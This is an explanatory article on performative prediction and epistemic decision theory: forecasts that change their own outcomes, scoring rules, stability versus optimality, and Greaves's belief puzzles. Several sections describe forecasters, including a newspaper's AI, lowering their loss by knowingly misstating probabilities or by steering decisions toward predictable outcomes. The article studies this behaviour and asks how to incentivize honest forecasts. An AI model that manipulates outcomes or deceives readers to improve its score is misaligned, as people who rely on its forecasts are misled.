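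Once the slope reaches 0.375, the forecast's influence is strong enough that the site does best by announcing that the concert will certainly sell out. Above a slope of 0.5, the formula for the best forecast no longer applies, because the loss curve bends downward and its lowest point is always at a forecast of 0 or 1.

A forecast needs much less influence to reach this point when the event is already likely. For a fixed point p* above one half, certainty becomes the best forecast at a slope of (1 − p*)/(1.5 − p*), which is about 0.17 when the fixed point is 90% and only 0.02 when it is 99%. Rounding 99% up to 100% adds very little squared error, so even a slight effect on the event is enough to outweigh it.

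The log score is stricter because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Under the log score, the ticket site's best forecast is about 0.77 instead of 0.80, and the true chance becomes 0.718. The site still exaggerates, but it would never forecast success with certainty while some chance of failure remained.

The row with the negative slope describes a self-defeating forecast. Fans who hear that a concert will probably sell out may not try for a ticket. The site does best by announcing 66.7%, below the honest figure, which encourages enough fans to raise the true chance to 70.8%. The site now understates the chance instead of overstating it, but the outcome again becomes more certain.

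The pollster in the election example is in the same position. The fixed point is about 78%, but the best announcement under squared error is about 70%. Announcing 70% worries enough supporters into voting that the favourite's true chance rises to 83%, and the pollster's expected loss falls from 0.173 to 0.156. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* reports simulations in which forecasters overstated likely events when the probability followed the forecast, and understated them when extreme forecasts pushed the probability back. This held for squared error, the log score and the spherical score, all of which are strictly proper.

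#### Forecasts about many people

A model that scores many people can push different groups in opposite directions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give an example with one feature, where μ is the feature's own effect and ε is the strength of the prediction's effect. The model whose forecasts are correct once deployed gives the feature a weight of θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the model with the lowest loss gives it a weight of θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

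If μ is 0.15 and ε is 0.25, the correct model forecasts 70% for people with X = +1 and 30% for people with X = −1. The lowest-loss model forecasts 80% and 20%, and the true rates become 72.5% and 27.5%. This model overstates the difference between the groups and widens it from 40 points to 45. If the event were dropping out of school, stronger pupils would drop out slightly less often than under the correct model, and weaker pupils slightly more often.

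#### Forecasters who share their influence

Sharing influence among several forecasters weakens the incentive. Suppose five equally popular ticket sites each have a fifth of the original site's effect on fans. If each does the best it can given the others' forecasts, all five announce about 0.714, much closer to the honest 0.70 than the single site's 0.80. Hardt and colleagues proved more generally that as the number of similar firms grows and each one's influence shrinks, each firm ends up with close to the best model for the existing data. Firms that collude regain a monopolist's influence, so the five sites would return to 0.80 if they colluded.

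Their limit on what a single firm can gain by steering is 4KP, where P is the firm's performative power and K is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. This limit is much too high to use as an estimate of the actual gain. The ticket site can move the chance of a sell-out at most 17.5 percentage points from 70%, by announcing a forecast of zero, so P is 0.175. Since K is 1, the limit is 0.7, while the actual gain is 0.005.

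#### Influence that leaves the variance alone

The variance of a yes-or-no event depends only on its probability, so a forecast that changes the probability also changes the variance, unless it replaces a probability p with 1 − p, such as 30% with 70%. A forecast of a quantity can change the average without changing the variance. Suppose an analyst forecasts next month's price of a share as m, and the forecast moves the average price to f(m) but leaves the spread around that average unchanged. The expected squared error is (m − f(m))² plus a constant, so the analyst minimises it by announcing a fixed point, a price m for which f(m) = m.

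The analyst again has an incentive to distort the forecast if it also changes the spread of possible prices. If pessimistic forecasts make the share more volatile as well as cheaper, the analyst can lower the expected error by being slightly too optimistic. So a forecast can strongly influence a quantity without giving the forecaster any reason to misstate it, as long as no forecast makes the quantity easier to predict than another.

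### Choosing among several fixed points

If several forecasts would each come true if given, the forecaster can steer the outcome by choosing among them, without saying anything false. Each such forecast is a fixed point, where the misstatement is zero and the loss is p(1 − p). This loss is highest at p = 1/2 and falls steadily on either side, so the middle one of any three fixed points never has the lowest loss.

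The same holds for every strictly proper scoring rule. If a forecaster's report stays fixed while the true probability q varies, the expected score is q times the score if the event happens plus (1 − q) times the score if it does not. This is a straight line when plotted against q, and each possible report has its own line. A proper rule guarantees that the honest report has the highest expected score at each q, so the honest forecaster's score follows the upper edge of these lines. That edge is a convex curve, which bends upwards, and the highest point on any stretch of it is at one of the ends. Honest forecasts therefore have their highest expected score at either the lowest or the highest fixed point.

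Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with three fixed points. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. The probability of a run is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9),$$

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true. Under squared error their losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. If the AI had to be honest, it would avoid the middle forecast and have no preference between a bank that is probably safe and one that is probably doomed.

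Without that restriction, its best forecast is that a run is certain, which makes the true probability 94.6% and lowers the loss to 0.054. The best low forecast is about 3%, which leaves an 8% chance of a run and a loss of 0.078. The high forecast does better because readers respond more strongly to a change in the forecast near 90% than near 10%, so exaggerating there changes the probability of a run more. Under the log score, the best forecast is about 97%, with a true probability of about 94%.

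Comparing forecasts with outcomes would reveal only one of the two kinds of steering. If an AI announced that runs were certain and 5% of the banks survived, someone would eventually notice the mismatch. If it announced 90% every time instead of 10%, its forecasts would match the outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because readers can rely on a forecast that equals the true probability. They add that one might want more than this, since some correct forecasts lead to much worse outcomes than others. Scoring rules designed to keep the highest-scoring forecast close to a fixed point still make the forecaster prefer some fixed points to others.

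#### Scoring rules that favour one outcome

Squared error and the log score treat an event and its opposite alike, so the fixed point with the lowest variance also has the best score. That isn't true of every strictly proper rule. Suppose a forecaster is scored by squared error but also receives a bonus of 1 whenever the event happens. A forecaster who can't influence the event expects the same bonus whatever they report, so honest reporting is still best. But a forecaster who can influence the event now has a direct reason to make it happen.

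For an event with a fixed point of 20% and a slope of 0.25, the best forecast under plain squared error is 5%, which lowers the true probability to about 16% and makes the outcome more predictable. With the bonus, the best forecast is 30%, which raises the true probability to 22.5% and makes the outcome less predictable. Under plain squared error, a forecaster who forecasts one half has no stake in whether the event happens. The bonus moves this neutral point to zero, so any positive forecast gives the forecaster a stake in making the event happen.

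The claim that rewarding accuracy favours low-variance outcomes therefore applies specifically to symmetric scoring rules. Under strictly proper rules in general, the forecaster prefers one extreme or the other, and the shape of the rule helps determine which.

### How inaccurate the best forecast can be

Under squared error, an interior forecast can be both honest and best only if the response curve is flat at the fixed point or the fixed point is exactly one half, and either would be a coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if a smooth response function is drawn at random from a distribution that does not concentrate on special cases, the probability that the best forecast is an interior fixed point is zero. The result holds for every twice-differentiable strictly proper scoring rule and any number of outcomes.

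Weak influence does not guarantee honest forecasts either. For any strictly proper rule and any interior fixed point, they constructed a response function with a slope below 1 for which another forecast scores better than that fixed point, even though the fixed point is the only honest forecast. They start with a world where every forecast comes true, so the forecaster clearly prefers a forecast more extreme than the fixed point. They then weaken the response very slightly, which leaves only this fixed point. Because the scores change only slightly, the forecaster still prefers the extreme forecast, which is now false.

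These theorems show that the best forecast is wrong but not by how much. For a yes-or-no event under squared error, a limit follows directly from the equation for the best forecast. The misstatement equals the slope times the distance from one half, and that distance is at most one half. Since the slope never exceeds the sensitivity, L,

$$|p-f(p)| \le \frac{L}{2}, \qquad |p-p^*| \le \frac{L}{2(1-L)}.$$

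The second limit is on the distance to the fixed point and applies only when L is below 1. For the ticket site, the two limits are 12.5 points for the misstatement, which is actually 7.5, and 16.7 points for the distance, which is actually 10.

The first limit cannot be improved for slopes up to one half, because some events reach it. If the slope is 0.25 and the fixed point is 83.3%, the best forecast is 100%, and the event then happens 87.5% of the time, exactly 12.5 points below the forecast. As the slope rises above one half, the largest misstatement shrinks, because the forecast cannot exceed 100% and the outcome follows it more and more closely.

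With n possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues measure the distance between two forecasts by squaring the difference in each outcome's probability, adding the squares and taking the square root. The limit on the misstatement becomes

$$\lVert p-f(p)\rVert \le L\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}},$$

and dividing by 1 − L gives the limit on the distance to the fixed point. For two outcomes this is the same limit as before, since the measure counts the error in both the event and its opposite.

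To see what typically happens, they simulated forecasts over five outcomes. For each simulated world, they drew five random probability distributions, one for what would follow if the forecaster announced each outcome as certain. A less confident forecast produced a mixture of the five, weighted by the probabilities in the forecast. They generated 1,000 worlds and searched each for the forecast with the best expected squared-error score, abandoning 52 because the search took more than two minutes.

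In the remaining 948 worlds, the average distance between the best forecast and the true probabilities was 0.100, roughly the error from moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Half of the distances were above 0.076 and a quarter were above 0.138. The average distance between the best forecast and the fixed point was larger, at 0.152.

Stronger influence was only loosely associated with larger errors (correlation 0.31). The position of the fixed point mattered more. When it was far from an even split among the five outcomes, the forecaster had a larger stake in the likely outcomes and misstated their probabilities more. The theoretical limit on the error was a poor guide to the error in any particular world, exceeding it by 0.40 on average.

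The simulations show that substantial errors can occur without a carefully chosen response function, but not how large such errors would be in practice, because the simulated forecaster is extremely powerful. Its forecast is the only thing that affects the probabilities, whereas a real forecast is usually one of many causes. The simulated forecaster also knows the response function exactly, while a real one would have to learn it.

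### Forecasts that guide a choice

Decision-makers often want conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen under each of their options. These avoid the circularity of a public forecast. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the option chosen, each option has a fixed probability of success, which is the correct forecast for that option. Boeken and colleagues show that forecasters still have an incentive to steer the decision.

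In an example adapted from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, a forecaster reports the chance of success for two options, and a decision-maker picks whichever has the higher forecast. Suppose the options are advertising campaigns with true chances of 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the decision-maker runs the first campaign and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the first campaign and 25% for the second, the decision-maker runs the second and the expected error falls to about 0.19.

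The manager's chance of success has halved, but the records don't show it. The forecast for the second campaign was exactly right, and nobody will ever test the badly wrong forecast for the first, because the manager never ran that campaign. Boeken and colleagues describe a traffic forecaster who does the same thing by predicting a terrible jam on a road that is hard to forecast, so that every driver takes a more predictable road.

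They also proved that changing the ordinary scoring rule cannot solve this in general. Suppose the manager picks an option with a 50% chance of success whenever the forecasts are close to correct, but a certain wrong report leads the manager to pick one with a 10% chance. If that report gives the second option a 15% chance, its expected squared error is 0.0925, compared with 0.25 for an honest report, even though it misstates the probability of success for the option the manager chooses.

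The theorem applies to any scoring rule, including squared error and the log score, under which some wrong forecast of an easy event scores better than a correct forecast of a hard one. It assumes the person choosing the rule does not know how the decision-maker will respond to forecasts. Someone who does know this can design a rule that rewards correct forecasts for the option chosen.

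## Choosing the target: lowest loss, stability, calibration or good outcomes

The ticket site can announce 70% and be right, or announce 80%, which is wrong by 7.5 points but has a lower expected loss. Someone has to decide which of these counts as success before the predictor is trained. They could also choose a different target, such as forecasts that pass a list of checks against outcomes, or more sold-out concerts.

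### Optimality and stability

When a lender replaces its model, the predictions change and so do the borrowers. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues keep the two changes apart by writing

$$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\varphi)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\varphi)$$

for the expected loss of a model φ on the data that result from deploying a possibly different model θ. Here z is one case, such as a borrower's features and whether they repaid, and ℓ is the loss. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces, so PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ). The two main targets are then

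$$\text{performatively optimal:}\quad \mathrm{PR}(\theta_{PO})\le \mathrm{PR}(\theta)\ \text{ for every available }\theta,$$

$$\text{performatively stable:}\quad \mathrm{DPR}(\theta_{PS},\theta_{PS})\le \mathrm{DPR}(\theta_{PS},\varphi)\ \text{ for every available }\varphi.$$

The optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is tested on the data that it would itself produce. The stable model has the lowest loss when, as in ordinary machine learning, all models are tested on the same data, in this case the data that the stable model produces. Retraining on those data therefore returns the same model.

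The formulas for the one-feature example, which its inventors describe as a biased coin, follow from these definitions. There, a forecast of ½ + θX makes the event happen with probability ½ + μX + εθX. On the data from a model with weight θ, the best-fitting weight is μ + εθ, because it reproduces the true rates. A stable model must already have that weight, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives

$$\theta_{PS}=\frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

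For the optimum, averaging the squared error over both values of X gives PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ². If ε is below one half, this is lowest at

$$\theta_{PO}=\frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With μ = 0.15 and ε = 0.25 as before, the weights are 0.2 and 0.3, and the forecasts for people with X = +1 match the ticket site's 70% and 80%.

Suppose a lender has deployed the optimal model, and an analyst finds that the event happens to 72.5% of the people with X = +1, not the 80% forecast. The analyst recommends a weight of 0.225, which would have reduced the loss on those data to 0.199. But when the lender switches, people respond to the new forecasts and the loss rises from 0.205 to 0.208. A second refit gives a weight of 0.206, and the loss rises again to 0.209. Each refit fits the existing data better, but it moves the lender from the optimum towards the stable model and slightly increases the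 loss once people respond.

### How far apart the targets can be

In that example the drift costs the lender only 0.005. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, every stable model lies close to every optimal one:

$$\lVert\theta_{PO}-\theta_{PS}\rVert\le\frac{2L_z\,\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

The sensitivity ε is the fastest rate at which the data can move as the model changes. L_z is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a data point moves, so it limits how much a change in the data can lower the loss. The last condition, strong convexity, means that on any fixed data the loss curves upwards around its lowest point at least as steeply as a certain parabola, so a model at distance d from the best fit has a loss at least γd²/2 higher.

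The proof compares the loss added by moving away from the stable model with the loss removed by changing the data, the same trade-off the ticket site faced when it exaggerated. Suppose the optimal model is at distance d from the stable one. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is at least γd²/2 higher than the stable model's. When each model is scored on the data it produces, the optimal model's loss is no higher, so the change in the data must reduce its loss by at least γd²/2. But changing the model by d moves the data by at most εd, which can reduce the loss by at most L_zεd. Therefore γd²/2 ≤ L_zεd, which rearranges to the bound.

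For the biased coin, γ is 2 and L_z is 1, so the two weights can differ by at most 0.25. They actually differ by 0.1.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that the bound can also be useless. In their example, deploying a model with parameter θ makes a quantity z equal to εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. With β = γ = 1, this is half the squared error minus half the square of z, so the deployer wants accuracy but also gains when z is far from zero. The performative risk is (½ − ε)θ². The stable model is θ = 0, which predicts that z will be zero and makes it zero. If ε is above one half, that model has the highest performative risk of any. If θ can range from −1 to 1 and ε is 0.75, the best models are at the two ends, at a distance of 1 from the stable one. The bound only places them within 1.5 of it, which is true of every model in the range.

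This loss is unusual because it reflects the deployer's interest in extreme outcomes, but plain squared error can have the same effect. Take the biased coin with μ = 0 and ε = 0.75. The stable model forecasts 50% for everyone, which matches the true rate, and has a loss of 0.25. A model that forecasts 100% for people with X = +1 and 0% for the rest changes the true rates to 87.5% and 12.5%, and its loss is 0.125.

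So the closeness theorem reassures a deployer whose predictions have little influence. Once the influence is strong, the deployer has to choose.

### The case for each

Most researchers treat optimality as the real goal, on the argument that the deployer bears the loss that occurs after deployment, whatever caused it, and the optimal model has the lowest such loss. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe stability mainly as a proxy for optimality that is easier to reach, because ordinary retraining often leads to it. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, whose opinions sound right to them because they hear only people who agree.

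However, nobody can confirm from a model's own data that it is optimal, because that requires knowing the loss of every other model on data that no one has collected. Stability is much easier to check, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, because one only has to collect data under the current model, fit the best model to them, and see whether it does any better on them than the current model.

Stable forecasts also match the true rates, provided that the available models can express those rates. Suppose a school district must give every pupil the same forecast, and half of its pupils have a 90% chance of graduating while the other half have a 50% chance. The stable forecast under squared error is then 70%, which is wrong for every pupil. In the biased coin example, the stable model is correct only because the true rates happen to have the same form as the model.

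The other attraction of stability is that it doesn't favour one fixed point over another. In the newspaper example, forecasts of a bank run at 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true, and all three are stable. The definition compares models only on one set of data at a time, so a predictor that aims for stability gains nothing by moving depositors from one fixed point to another. The bank is still at risk, because the newspaper has to print one of the three forecasts, and which one a training procedure finds can depend on where it starts.

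A stable forecast may not exist, as in the case of the health ministry that closes schools at a 50% forecast. Even when a single stable model exists, finding it can be computationally intractable if predictions strongly influence outcomes. Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid both problems in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* by letting the deployer choose a model at random from several. They call the mixture stable if no single model would have a lower average loss than the mixture on the data the mixture produces.

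The ministry's coin toss between 49.9% and 50% very nearly qualifies. It has a loss of 0.2503, while the best single forecast on the data it produces, 50%, has a loss of 0.2500. Farina and Perdomo proved that such mixtures can always be learned, however people respond to the forecasts, as long as the loss meets some standard conditions. But the guarantee covers only the average, and each of the ministry's two forecasts is badly wrong on its own.

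The ministry's mixture is also close to optimal, since no forecast it could publish has a loss below 0.25. Farina and Perdomo regard it as an open question when stable and optimal solutions coincide. They consider the question important because researchers now have reliable ways to reach stability but few ways to reach optimality.

### Calibrated forecasts with the worst possible loss

A deployer could ask for less than a best-fitting model and require only that the forecasts agree with outcomes on a list of checks. For yes-or-no events, Perdomo calls a predictor performatively multicalibrated if

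$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(x,p)\,(y-p)\,]\,\big|\le\tau\quad\text{for every check }c\text{ on the list},$$

where x is a person's features, p is the forecast they received, y is what then happened to them, and τ is a small tolerance. If the only check is c = 1, the average forecast must match the average outcome, which is all that Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani asked for in 1954. A check that equals 1 for girls who received a forecast of 30%, and 0 for everyone else, requires that about 30% of those girls have the outcome. With a long enough list, the forecast has to equal the true probability for every kind of person.

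A learner who randomises can always find a predictor like this. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data halves it. An opinion poll's sampling error shrinks at the same rate, so people's reactions to the forecasts don't make the problem harder in this respect.

With the right checks, the predictor is also stable under squared error. If the checks include the predictor's forecast minus one half and a rival model's forecast minus one half, then both models have nearly the same loss on the real data as they would if every outcome followed the predictor's stated probabilities. The predictor's forecasts would then be the true probabilities, and no rival could beat them because squared error is a proper scoring rule. So no rival can beat the predictor by more than a small margin on the real data.

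All this sounds like success. Perdomo then constructs a case in which such a predictor does about as badly as possible. There are no features, so a forecast is just a number p. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the event is one point more likely than the forecast, and if the forecast is above 50%, it is one point less likely:

$$f(p)=\begin{cases}p+0.01 & \text{if } p\le 0.5,\\ p-0.01 & \text{if } p>0.5.\end{cases}$$

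No single forecast matches the true probability, but the forecaster can toss a coin to choose between 50% and 50.1%. The true probability is 51% after a forecast of 50%, and 49.1% after a forecast of 50.1%. The average forecast and the average outcome are both 50.05%, so the errors cancel. A check could detect these errors only if it treated 50% and 50.1% very differently. The theorem covers only checks that vary continuously with the forecast, and the forecaster can pass any of those by moving the two forecasts closer together.

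The expected squared error of this predictor is 0.25. If the forecaster had always announced 0%, the event would have happened 1% of the time and the loss would have been 0.01. Always announcing 100% would have given the same loss. Perdomo gives 0.25 as the highest performative risk in the example. The exact peak is 0.2501, at forecasts of 49% and 51%, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

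Perdomo says the calibrated predictor explains none of the variance in outcomes, which is true because the variance and the squared error are both 0.25. A forecaster who always announces 0% doesn't explain any variance either, but has a low loss because outcomes hardly vary under that forecast.

Calibration also helps very little here. Every possible forecast, including 0% and 100%, is wrong by exactly one percentage point, and the coin-tossing forecaster differs only because its errors cancel. A forecaster willing to accept a one-point error could have made the outcome almost certain by forecasting 0% or 100%. The example is a worst case, built to show that agreement with outcomes doesn't guarantee a low loss, and it gives no reason to think that calibrated forecasts usually do this badly.

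Squared error also has no preference between 0% and 100% here, even if the event is a bank failure.

### Putting the outcome into the loss

A deployer who cares whether the bank fails can include that in the loss. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) contrasts the squared error (ŷ − y)² with the loss 1 − y, where ŷ is the prediction and y = 1 is the good outcome. The second loss leaves out ŷ and penalizes only bad outcomes.

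A pupil might have a 60% chance of graduating if the school labels them "on track" and a 75% chance if it labels them "at risk", because the warning brings extra teaching. "On track" would be wrong 40% of the time and "at risk" 75% of the time, so a school that wants accurate labels chooses "on track" and the pupil gets no extra teaching. A school that instead minimises 1 − y, where y is 1 if the pupil graduates and 0 otherwise, chooses "at risk".

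The label is then wrong for three out of four such pupils. It works as a request for help, but it will mislead anyone who reads it as a forecast, such as a parent or a college.

The school could also combine the two losses as (ŷ − y)² + λ(1 − y). Switching to "at risk" adds 0.35 wrong labels per pupil and prevents 0.15 failures to graduate, so it lowers the combined loss only if λ is above about 2.3. The right λ can't be determined from data about pupils, so someone has to decide whether a graduation is worth more than 2.3 wrong labels.

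*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) argues that accuracy is not a neutral target, because choosing it also involves a judgement about social preferences. Maximising accuracy gives every correct prediction the same value, whoever it concerns, and every incorrect one no value. If the school values predictions this way, it withholds the extra teaching.

Kim and Perdomo postpone the choice by training one predictor to estimate the probability of the good outcome for each person under each possible decision, here 60% and 75%. A school can then choose any loss and find the best decision without retraining the predictor. They call this a performative omnipredictor and prove that one exists for any collection of bounded losses, including losses that contradict each other. It can be fairly simple even if the process behind the outcomes is very complicated, because it has to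 be accurate only in ways that matter for the chosen losses and the decision rules it is compared with.

The method assumes that predictions change outcomes but not features, so it doesn't cover applicants who close credit lines to improve their scores. It also needs data from people who received decisions at random, which for the school would mean withholding warnings from some pupils who needed them. The same omnipredictor would work equally well for someone who wanted pupils to fail, so a person still has to pick the loss.

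### Better performance or manipulation

Researchers who agree on this mathematics take opposite views of the ticket site's 80% announcement. The performative prediction literature calls it the performative optimum. Perdomo writes that a good predictor "needs to actively steer the data", and by that standard a site that keeps announcing 70% could do better. Oesterheld and colleagues want forecasts that readers can rely on, so they consider announcing 80% dishonest and look for scoring rules that would discourage it.

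Whether a lower loss is a benefit depends on what the loss is for. Suppose the concert venue hires staff according to the forecast and pays for every mismatch. The squared error then represents a real expense, and the venue saves money when sell-outs become more predictable. For a fan deciding whether to hurry, the score is only a way to get an honest forecast from the site. The fan gains nothing from the lower loss and gets a forecast that is too high.

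"Steering" has two meanings, which obscures some of this disagreement. Kim and Perdomo use it for moving people towards better outcomes, such as graduation. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use it for any change in the data that lowers the deployer's loss, and their example is a platform that can "push consumption towards a distribution more favorable to its objectives". They therefore tie it to market power. If the loss is squared error, a school could steer in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's sense by making a struggling pupil's failure more certain.

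The newspaper's forecast of a bank run shows what each target would accept:

| Target | Forecast of a run | True chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest squared error | 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |
| Stability or calibration | 10%, 60% or 90% | the same as the forecast | 0.09, 0.24 or 0.09 |
| Fewest runs | about 1% | 8.1% | 0.079 |
| Fewest runs among correct forecasts | 10% | 10% | 0.09 |

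The last row combines two targets by allowing only forecasts that would come true and picking the one with the best outcome. This raises the chance of a run by about two percentage points compared with aiming only for fewer runs, but depositors can believe what they read. The newspaper would need to know where the fixed points are, and someone would need the authority to say that fewer runs are better, though hardly anyone would disagree. A video platform choosing among several self-fulfilling predictions of what its users will enjoy would find it much harder to say which is best, and for whom.

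## What a rational believer should do when belief changes the odds

A belief can change the odds of its own truth even if nobody publishes it. A speaker who is sure she will forget her lines is more likely to forget them. Philosophers who ask what she should believe must choose, like the ticket site, between a belief that is correct once she holds it and one with a lower expected error.

Epistemic decision theory rates credences, which are degrees of confidence from 0 to 1, by their expected accuracy, much as ordinary decision theory rates actions by their expected benefit. Its supporters argue that credences should obey rules such as the laws of probability because obeying them is a good way to be accurate. At first they considered only facts that a believer's credences could not affect. The philosopher Hilary Greaves dropped that restriction in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), seven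 years before Perdomo and colleagues did something similar for machine learning.

### Leap, Promotion and the imps

Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, work through three of Greaves's cases using squared error. In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will make it is x, his chance of making it is exactly x, so any credence he adopts is correct. His expected squared error is then just the variance, x(1 − x), which is zero whether he is certain that he will land safely or certain that he will fall.

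In Promotion, Alice has an insecure boss who prefers to promote people who lack confidence. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. The only fixed point is one half. Her expected squared error is

$$(2x-1)^2 + x(1-x),$$

where the first term is the misstatement. If Alice moves from 50% to 60%, the misstatement adds 0.04 and the variance falls by only 0.01. So one half is also her most accurate credence, even though it makes the outcome as unpredictable as possible.

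The two answers agree only because the fixed point is exactly one half. Suppose a milder boss gives Alice a chance of 1 − x/2 when her credence is x. The fixed point is now two thirds, with an expected error of 0.222. If Alice is 62.5% confident, her chance is 68.75% and her expected error is lower, at 0.219. To be as accurate as possible, she would have to hold a credence she knows is too low.

Oesterheld and colleagues point out that Greaves's characters knowingly adopt incorrect beliefs because of how several propositions are connected. In the best-known case, Emily sees a child playing on the grass. Ten more children, the "imps", are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each imp will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2.

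If Emily believes what she sees, that there is a child on the grass, each of the ten other children has a 50% chance of coming out. Her best option is a credence of one half about each, for a total expected error of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she instead convinces herself that the grass is empty, all ten are certain to come out, and she can be certain that they will. She is then completely wrong about the child on the grass and completely right about the other ten, for a total error of 1. Greaves calls this an "epistemic bribe".

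With squared error, taking the bribe reduces Emily's total error only if there are at least five children in the summerhouse. With four, believing the obvious and denying it would both give a total error of 1. Under the log score, she would lower her credence only to about 6%. Konek and Levinstein add that for any measure of accuracy, there is a case in which taking the bribe is the most accurate option.

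### Evidential, causal and deliberational answers

The evidential version of the theory rates a credence by the accuracy one should expect given that one holds it. For a credence p, this expected accuracy is calculated using the probability f(p). Treutlein and Hudson observe in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that the best credence is therefore the performatively optimal one. Under this version, Bob should be certain one way or the other, Alice should have a credence of one half, and Emily should take the bribe.

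The causal version rates a credence by the accuracy that adopting it would cause. Bob, Alice and Emily all change the odds by what they believe, so both versions give the same answer in each case. The two versions can disagree when a credence is a sign of the outcome but not a cause of it.

Suppose a student is waiting for the result of an exam that the examiners have already marked. Confident students pass more often, and those with credence p pass with probability 0.7 + 0.25(p − 0.7), the same formula as for the ticket site. Under the evidential version, she should be 80% confident, because students with that credence have the lowest expected error. But her confidence can't change her mark. If she finds herself 80% confident, she should lower her credence, because students who are 80% confident pass less than 80% of the time. The same reasoning applies until she reaches 70%.

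Under the deliberational version of causal theory, a believer should hold a belief only if it still looks best after they take into account that they hold it. For the student, that belief is 70%, the fixed point. Treutlein and Hudson therefore match this version with performative stability.

The match holds only if the belief doesn't cause the outcome. Every credence is stable for Bob, but if he is 70% confident, he can see that becoming certain would make him more accurate, so deliberation would still lead him to 0 or 1.

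### The case for choosing accurate beliefs by their effects

A consequentialist about belief holds that what one should believe depends on how good the results are, measured by accuracy. The simplest argument for this view is that Emily knows refusing the bribe will leave her with a total error of 2.5 instead of 1. If accuracy is all that matters to her, it is hard to explain why she should refuse. The approach also has uses beyond such puzzles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* mentions philosophers of science who use it to explain how science as a whole can succeed even if individual scientists are irrational.

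A consequentialist can also give an answer when no credence is correct. Suppose a yoga student will manage a handstand if her credence that she will is at most 50%, and will fail if it is higher. If she is 50% confident of success and 50% confident of failure, she succeeds, and her squared errors add up to 0.5. If she keeps that confidence in success but lowers her confidence in failure to 0%, she still succeeds, and the total falls to 0.25. But credences of 50% and 0% don't add up to 100%, so they break the laws of probability. In 2013, the philosopher Michael Caie accepted this result and argued that breaking those laws can be rational.

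That is a serious problem for a theory whose supporters had hoped to justify the laws of probability. Emily's case is worse, because on this theory what she should believe about the child in front of her depends on how many others are in the summerhouse. *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* (Berker, 2013) compares such trade-offs to those in ethics, where putting good results first can lead to implausible conclusions about what to do. Greaves took the imps example to show that theories based on accuracy cannot capture the ordinary idea of rational belief.

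### Judging the belief apart from the act

Konek and Levinstein think accuracy can explain why Emily should refuse. They distinguish having a belief from the act of adopting it. The act, like any other, is good or bad because of what it causes, but a belief is good if it fits the world.

In an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on both the list and the detective's notes but the basket contains margarine, the shopper should change the basket and the detective should change the notes. Desires are like the list and beliefs are like the notes.

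Konek and Levinstein consider a credence irrational if the believer should judge that some other credence fits the world better. She takes account of how her present credence has affected the world, but holds the world fixed while comparing alternatives. The same comparison defines a stable model. If Emily has taken the bribe, there is a child in front of her and ten more are about to appear, so being certain of all eleven would fit the world better than her own beliefs do. If she switched to those beliefs, the ten children would become less likely to come out and her accuracy would fall. Konek and Levinstein count that against switching, but not in favour of her current beliefs.

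The different approaches give these credences:

| Case | Evidential | Deliberational | Konek and Levinstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | 0% or 100% | 0% or 100% | any |
| Promotion | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Promotion with the milder boss | 62.5% | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Emily, about the child she can see | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The marked exam | 80% | 70% | 70% |

Their best argument is that accuracy can be a reason for almost any act. Building the Large Hadron Collider gave physicists more accurate beliefs, but a government that refused to fund it would not have held an irrational belief by refusing. Making oneself believe something in order to be more accurate later is the same kind of act. This explains why one can feel torn about Emily, since taking the bribe may be the best thing for her to do even though it leaves her with an irrational belief.

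Emily still gives up accuracy by refusing. Konek and Levinstein reply with an analogy about choosing a birthday present for one's partner. Buying her socks and giving her a pill that makes her want socks would match the present to her wishes more reliably than guessing what she wants, but it would be the wrong way to do it. Similarly, a believer should achieve accuracy by fitting beliefs to the world, not by changing the world to fit the beliefs. The analogy is persuasive, but it changes the goal from accuracy to accuracy achieved in a particular way.

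Konek and Levinstein also need an extra rule that someone who knows the objective chances must use them, instead of her own credences, to estimate accuracy. Without this rule, Emily could judge her beliefs by her own credences, and once she was certain that the grass was empty, she would expect those beliefs to be perfectly accurate. Konek and Levinstein concede that the rule would give the wrong answer if the imps rewarded her for false beliefs about the chances themselves.

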